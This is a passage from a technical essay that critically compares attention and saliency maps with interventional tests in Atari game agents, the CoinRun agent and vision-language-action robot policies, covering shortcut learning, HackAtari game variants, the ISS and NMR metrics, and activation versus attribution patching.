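In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that first turn the picture into a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then use that list to choose an action. They converted the trained agents into decision trees, which can be read as a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests in the Pong tree compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and made little use of the ball.

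The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%, so an agent can line itself up with the ball by copying the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary convolutional agents, whose importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, the agents did no better than random play. This shows that they needed to see the opponent, though agents trained with two paddles on the screen might also play badly because a screen with only one is unfamiliar.

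A second version of the game avoids that problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball should be unaffected, but an agent that copies the opponent should miss. Blüml and colleagues tested six types of agent that had not trained on this version. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21 points.

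| Training algorithm | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

For five of the six, the collapse is strong evidence that the agents' actions depended on the opponent's position. The actions may also have depended on other things, since an agent that loses by 15 still wins about six points a game, while random play wins hardly any. IMPALA is an exception, which counts against the paper's statement that deep agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm. Blüml and colleagues think the algorithm or its larger network might be responsible, but they describe the PPO agents' network in two incompatible ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which it was.

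Others had suspected this problem before Delfosse and colleagues called it previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball with agents whose opponent follows it only part of the time. The first group played better but seemed to be "using the opponent's paddle position as an additional indicator of ball position", and so seemed likely to generalise poorly.

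The importance maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. People who know Pong misread the maps because they assumed that an agent watches the ball to hit it and the opponent to shoot past it. A heatmap cannot show what an agent uses each object for. In this case, the decision tree suggested the right hypothesis, and the altered game confirmed it.

The finding may not apply to every Pong agent. Greydanus and colleagues inferred from their maps that their Pong agent was playing a memorised series of moves. Of the 40 explanations in Atrey and colleagues' survey, this is one of the 37 presented without a test. A reasonable first test would be to keep the opponent motionless.

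### Editing the network in CoinRun

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network instead of the game. Researchers did this in 2020 with an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges hazards to reach a coin and a program generates each new level. They used gradients to find which features in a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's value estimate, and the features appeared to correspond to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

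If the network detected buzzsaws with the feature labelled "buzzsaw", removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws without changing the rest of its play. To test this, the researchers edited the weights by hand and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
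|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The first edit increased collisions with buzzsaws about 34-fold and had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This is much stronger support than any map alone could give, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it. The test also measured the agent's actions, whereas the maps had concerned its value estimate. However, the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the original agent hit them even more often, in 32.2% of levels, when the researchers made them invisible.

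The variety of the levels may have made this possible. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, it seemed to memorise how many steps remained, and the features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects. It completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels, compared with about 99% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers suggest that networks develop features people can recognise only when training is varied enough, but they call the idea highly unproven. If they are right, agents trained on Atari games are unlikely to develop such features, because the games start in much the same way every time.

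Confirming that an agent detects an object doesn't show how the object affects its behavior. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues cite work by di Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin elsewhere and found that trained agents avoided it and went to the end of the level. In the original game, a saliency map that highlighted the coin would have been consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level.

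### Altered games on a larger scale

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses on two games, partly because few Atari games could be edited at the time. *HackAtari* (2024) later introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 the collection included more than 224 variations on 33 games. The program makes them by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs, so the game itself still draws the picture.

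Blüml and colleagues used it to look for shortcuts across many games. They chose mostly changes that make a game easier, because a drop in score on a harder game would be little evidence of a shortcut. About 130 people played 15 of the altered games, and their scores rose on 13. All the deep agents did much worse on most of the altered games, and even IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10.

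In Seaquest without enemies, one of these games, DQN's score fell from 5,916 points to 268 and PPO's from 1,836 to 0. These agents had evidently learned little about how to score except by shooting. But the result gives no evidence about the oxygen bar, and a low score alone isn't enough to identify what an agent was responding to. The motionless Pong opponent is more informative because it distinguishes between two specific explanations, which most of the variations were not designed to do.

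Results for one agent also transfer poorly to another. In Beylier and colleagues' experiment, the DQN agents lost almost their entire score when the Breakout bricks were recoloured. Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, and their DQN agents scored 144, compared with 123 before. Perhaps red was a milder change, since some of the bricks are red in the original game. But when Blüml and colleagues recoloured the paddle and ball, the score fell to 4.

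Two projects from 2026 should make such tests faster and more exact. *JAXtari* (2026) provides Atari-style games whose source code researchers can modify, and runs them fast enough to compare many agents, training runs and variants. Maier and colleagues reproduced the console itself, matching the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Their version also lets researchers trace a pixel back to the memory and program that produced it. They argue that researchers have lacked a known mechanism against which to check explanations of game-playing agents.

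The emulator can show how the game works, but not how the agent does. An experimenter could use it to find exactly which pixels change with the oxygen level, which would help them change the oxygen and nothing else. The agent's network would remain opaque, and they would still need an experiment to test whether the agent surfaces because of those pixels.

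## Do the attention maps of robot policies match what interventions find?

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "close the jar" and outputs movements. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, usually without a reward, unlike the driving agents discussed earlier. These robots can therefore provide evidence about attention in systems that act, but not about how training for reward affects attention.

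The side-effect argument still applies, because an imitation objective scores only the movements, not the attention map. Imitation also allows a network to predict much of the next movement from the arm's position without using the cameras, since a demonstrator's next movement usually continues the last one. Zhang and colleagues object that attention weights do not establish what a robot's actions depended on. They cite reports that some policies keep producing similar movements when the images are completely masked, and they developed a saliency map based on interventions as an alternative.

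### Blurring random parts of the picture

Their Interventional Significance Score, or ISS, estimates how strongly the action depends on each part of the image. For a single moment, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original images and record its action.
2. Make a random mask by laying a 7-by-7 grid over the image and deciding by chance which cells to keep.
3. Replace the other cells with a blurred copy of the image.
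4. Run the policy again and calculate the squared change in the action, δ.
5. Repeat with many masks, and score each location by the average change when it was blurred.

With N masks and a probability p of keeping a cell, the score of location i is

ISSᵢ = Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖᵢ) / N(1 − p)

where mₖᵢ is 1 if mask k kept the location and 0 if it blurred it. The denominator is the number of masks expected to blur the location.

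Suppose a picture has three parts, and we use four masks with p = 0.5:

| Parts blurred | Squared change in action |
|---|---|
| Gripper and wall | 4 |
| Gripper and jar | 9 |
| Jar | 5 |
| Wall | 0 |

The gripper's score is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, the jar's is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, and the wall's is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The wall scores 2 even though blurring it alone changes nothing, because one mask blurred it together with the gripper. Every location's score includes some of this background level, so only the differences between scores are informative.

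Blurring several parts of the image at once can reveal effects that blurring them one by one misses. If both the front camera and the robot's wrist camera show the jar, blurring it in one view may change nothing, but some masks will blur it in both. However, the images become very unnatural. Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks and p = 0.3, so a typical mask blurs about 70% of the picture. The calculation also takes 5.18 seconds for each moment, about 66 times as long as running the policy once, so it is useful for analysing recordings but too slow to use while the robot is moving.

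### How much of the score falls on the background

Zhang and colleagues then use ISS to measure how far a policy depends on things that should not matter. Their simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of the objects and surfaces needed for the task, or "nuisance", which covers walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio, or NMR, is the share of the highest-scoring locations that are nuisance:

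NMR = top-scoring locations in the nuisance region / all top-scoring locations

If the top tenth of an image's scores covers 1,000 pixels and 300 of them are on the wall, the NMR is 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues tested a policy called π0.5 after training it further on 3,600 recordings of 18 tasks. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at those tasks and 24% of attempts at 23 new ones. Across all 41 tasks, the correlation between NMR and success was −0.77, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where its actions seemed to depend more on the background. They conclude that NMR predicts how well a policy generalises.

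The correlation is strong, but it compares tasks rather than policies, and some tasks are harder than others. The policy never managed to put a ring onto a square peg, although it had trained on this task, yet it pulled a USB stick out of a computer in 98% of attempts without any training on that task. Tasks with small targets may be difficult because they require precision, and the background also fills more of the picture in these tasks. Even a map with randomly scattered bright patches would then have a higher NMR on the harder tasks. The 205 points behind the correlation come from testing the same 41 tasks with five random seeds, so they are not independent observations. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cut-offs and highlight the top 10% because it gave the strongest correlation, though the others also gave negative correlations. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same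 task would remove most of the differences in difficulty.

A high NMR isn't always a fault. Zhang and colleagues count shadows as nuisance cues, but the gripper's shadow on the table could help a policy estimate the gripper's height.

### Attention on a test made for ISS

To compare ISS with attention, Zhang and colleagues altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 recordings by changing the texture, warping the shapes or blurring patches. For each recording, they measured how much the action and each kind of saliency map changed. They reasoned that a faithful map should change more when the action changes more. The correlations between the two changes in the three tests were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. A map of token norms, which shows the size of the numbers stored at each location, had the lowest correlations, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40.

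The comparison favored ISS. The patch test makes its patches with the same grid, probability and blurred filling that ISS uses for its masks. These shared masks cannot fully explain ISS's lead over attention, because the lead is 0.14 to 0.16 in every test, including the two that do not use them. But all three tests measure the effect on the policy by the squared change in its action, and ISS is calculated from the same quantity. If an altered background makes the policy's actions less stable, the ISS map and the action can change together for that reason alone.

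A more basic problem is that the test doesn't measure whether the maps are bright in the right places. Zhang and colleagues measure the change in a map by cosine similarity, which compares the original and altered maps pixel by pixel. If we turned every ISS map upside down, the similarities and correlations would stay the same. The upside-down maps would still score higher than attention, even though they would mark the wrong parts of the picture.

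The choice of attention layer also matters. Zhang and colleagues used attention weights from the last layer of the vision encoder, which processes the images before the network combines them with the instruction. The map for a given picture is the same whether the robot has to open a drawer or close a jar, so it was poorly suited to showing what the action depended on. Its lower correlations are weak evidence about attention in the later layers, where the network chooses its movements.

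The published maps for the jar-closing task do suggest a real difference. Attention and token norms spread over the background, while ISS highlights the gripper and the lid in the wrist camera's view. But in the front camera's view, between 24% and 56% of ISS's top locations fall in the nuisance region, depending on how the image was altered. A bright patch of attention over the background could therefore be correct for that view. Moving the jar a few centimetres or changing the wall behind it would be a fairer test of both maps, because neither method uses such changes to make its map.

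### How much does the picture matter?

Even a faithful heatmap of the picture leaves out how much the picture matters compared with the robot's other inputs. Many policies also receive the positions of the robot's own joints. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, replaced all the image data with zeros, then did the same with the body data, and recorded how far the action moved each time. They define the image's share of the influence as

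image share = image effect / (image effect + body effect)

For a policy called X-VLA, the image had an effect of 0.67 and the body data had an effect of 1.59 on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, which gives the image a share of 29.6%. On one set of tasks for a simulated Google robot, the effects were 0.99 and 0.07, so the image's share was 93.4%. The shares differ mostly because the body data had a much larger effect on LIBERO.

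All-zero inputs are extremely unnatural, so the exact shares are uncertain. But if an attention map's colours are scaled to its own brightest patch, the map could look the same in both settings, even though the policy relied mainly on its cameras in only one.

### A person in the background

In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direct conflict between attention and intervention in a world action model. In this type of policy, a video generator predicts how the scene will develop, and a second network, the action head, turns the generator's internal numbers into movements. Qiu and colleagues wanted to know why the predicted videos were often plausible even when the robot's movements were wrong.

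They first averaged the action head's attention weights over all heads and drew them over the scene. In most cases the map roughly located the robot's hands, but it often missed the place where a hand met an object. When the right hand was reaching for a banana, much of the attention was on the motionless left hand and the table.

They then replaced the generator's internal numbers at one location at a time and measured how far the action moved. In the example they show, replacing them with an average value had the greatest effect at the location of a person standing in the background. Replacing them with zeros had a strong effect across the whole background.

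One interpretation is that the attention map is misleading. A low weight on the person may have multiplied large values, or information about the person may have moved to other locations before the action head read it. A small transformer between the video generator and the action head's attention layers mixes information from different locations, so a high weight on the hand could bring in information about the person. The attention map and the intervention would then both be correct, because the map shows where the action head read and the intervention shows where the information came from.

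The other interpretation is that the intervention pushed the network outside its normal range, since the action head had probably never received a location filled with zeros. Qiu and colleagues' own figures help to decide between the two. On recordings where they had marked the area in which hand and object meet, they altered that area and a sample of the background separately, and divided one effect by the other:

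ratio = change in action from altering the contact area / change from altering the background

They did this for the original policy and for one trained with a method called AGRA.

| Replacement | Original policy | Policy trained with AGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
| Shuffled numbers | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Numbers from elsewhere in the scene | 8.36 | 10.19 |

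With average values, the original policy was more than eight times as sensitive to the contact area as to the background. Values that the network itself had produced for other parts of the scene gave almost the same ratio. The ratio was much lower with zeros, which suggests that zeros disturb the network wherever they appear. The strong effect of the whole background in the example is therefore probably partly an artefact.

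The bright patch over the person is harder to explain away, because the average value also highlighted that area. But that was one example, and Qiu and colleagues rescaled each heatmap so that its largest effect had full brightness. The patch therefore shows that no other location mattered more, but the effect could still have been small. Removing the person from the room and running the policy again would show whether its movements depended on the person. On average, the original policy's actions depended mainly on the area around the working hand, so an attention map that is bright over both hands is roughly right, though too coarse to distinguish the working hand from the idle one.

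### When attention and intervention agree

AGRA also provides a case where the two methods agree. It adds a term to the training loss that pulls the video generator's internal numbers towards those of DINOv2, an image network that separates objects from their surroundings more clearly. After this training, more of the action head's attention fell on the contact area, the ratios in the table rose, and the heatmaps of the intervention's effects were brightest around the hand and the object. The robot's success rate at picking up and placing familiar objects rose from 34% to 80%, measured over 50 attempts.

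This is encouraging, but the agreement is only between averages for two versions of a policy. The extra loss changed the numbers that both methods depend on, so it could have changed the attention and the sensitivity independently. If attention is a good guide to influence, replacing the locations with the highest attention weights in a frame should change the action most. A frame-by-frame correlation between the attention and sensitivity maps would test this.

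It is also unclear how much of the better performance came from ignoring the background. In simulation, where the scenes were simpler, the same training raised the success rate only from 58.4% to 61.8% in a comparison with limited data. Qiu and colleagues found that the original policy in simulation often grasped the object but then let it slip, which better use of the images could not fix. This fits their view that AGRA helps mainly with cluttered real scenes. They also tested the real robot with a different tablecloth, but combined the result with those for different plates, so the effect of the tablecloth alone is unknown.

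### Colouring a few percent of the attention

In other work, authors still go straight from an attention map to a claim about decisions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, train a robot policy with help from a network that has learned to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The method comes closer to reinforcement learning than the others, because it adds a reward to the imitation objective:

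loss = imitation loss − 0.1 × reward

The reward is higher when the network predicts that an action will lead to something like a successful demonstration. The training procedure calculates directly how to change the action to increase the reward, rather than having the policy learn by trial and error.

Liu and colleagues plot the attention from the action to the image and find that it consistently falls on the object the robot is handling. They conclude that attention "dynamically grounds decision-making on task-relevant contact regions rather than background context". This means that the robot's decisions depend on those regions, but the evidence they offer is the attention maps themselves.

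The maps also colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention and leave the rest blank, which weakens this evidence further. If an object received 5% of the attention in a concentrated patch and the other 95% was spread thinly over the background, the map could show only the object, even though the thinly spread attention can still matter.

They also tested the policy in simulated scenes with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds, where its success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.7% in clean scenes. This is good evidence that the policy copes with distractions, but the same policy without their method coped just as well, scoring 80.2% with distractions and 80.1% in clean scenes. The robustness therefore can't be credited to their method's effect on attention. The test also records only success, so it doesn't show whether the actions depended on the coloured patches. To find out, one could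 take a single frame, change only the background while keeping the robot and the object fixed, and compare the next movement with the movement after a change to the object.

### A shortcut that works in only one model

Interventions take time because the network has to run again for every change, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares such an estimate with the effect measured by intervention in two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

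They altered the instructions and left the images alone. Some changes were small, such as replacing a word with a synonym or "apple" with "fruit". Others reversed a direction, named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the whole instruction. They then used activation patching, which takes the network's internal numbers at one layer from a run with the original instruction and inserts them into a run with the altered one. If M is the error of the predicted movement compared with the demonstration, the effect of a layer is

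effect = M(altered run with the original numbers inserted) − M(altered run)

A negative effect means the inserted numbers brought the movement closer to the demonstration, so the layer carried useful information about the instruction. Testing each layer and position requires a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation of gradients:

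estimated effect = (original numbers − altered numbers) · gradient of M

The estimate assumes that the error keeps changing at the same rate from the altered numbers to the original ones. Suppose a layer has a single number a, which is 0 in the altered run and 3 in the original run, and the error is (a − 1)². The gradient at 0 is −2, so the estimate is 3 × (−2) = −6. But the error rises from 1 to 4, so the real effect is +3, and the estimate has both the wrong size and the wrong sign.

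In GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The errors were worst for reversed directions. In several of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect was close to zero or slightly positive while the real effect was strongly negative, so the estimates missed layers where restoring the original direction clearly improved the movement. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

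GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for reading the instruction and images, while π0.5 processes them in the same layers as the action. Wulff and Cangelosi only hypothesize that differences like this are linked to their results, since the models differ in other ways too.

Wulff and Cangelosi also found that naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect on either policy. If a robot reaches for a jar whether the instruction names the jar or an absent object, bright attention over the jar is poor evidence that the robot reached there because of the instruction. They measured predicted movements in recorded scenes and did not let the robot act, so whether a robot would reach this way remains to be tested.

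When an attention map disagrees with a gradient-based estimate, the estimate may be wrong, even if the same method worked well in another policy. Zhang and colleagues hope to speed up ISS by replacing its random masks with a similar gradient calculation. They developed ISS on π0.5, where Wulff and Cangelosi found that gradient-based estimates fail for instructions. The estimates might still work for images, but someone would first have to compare them with the results from random masks.
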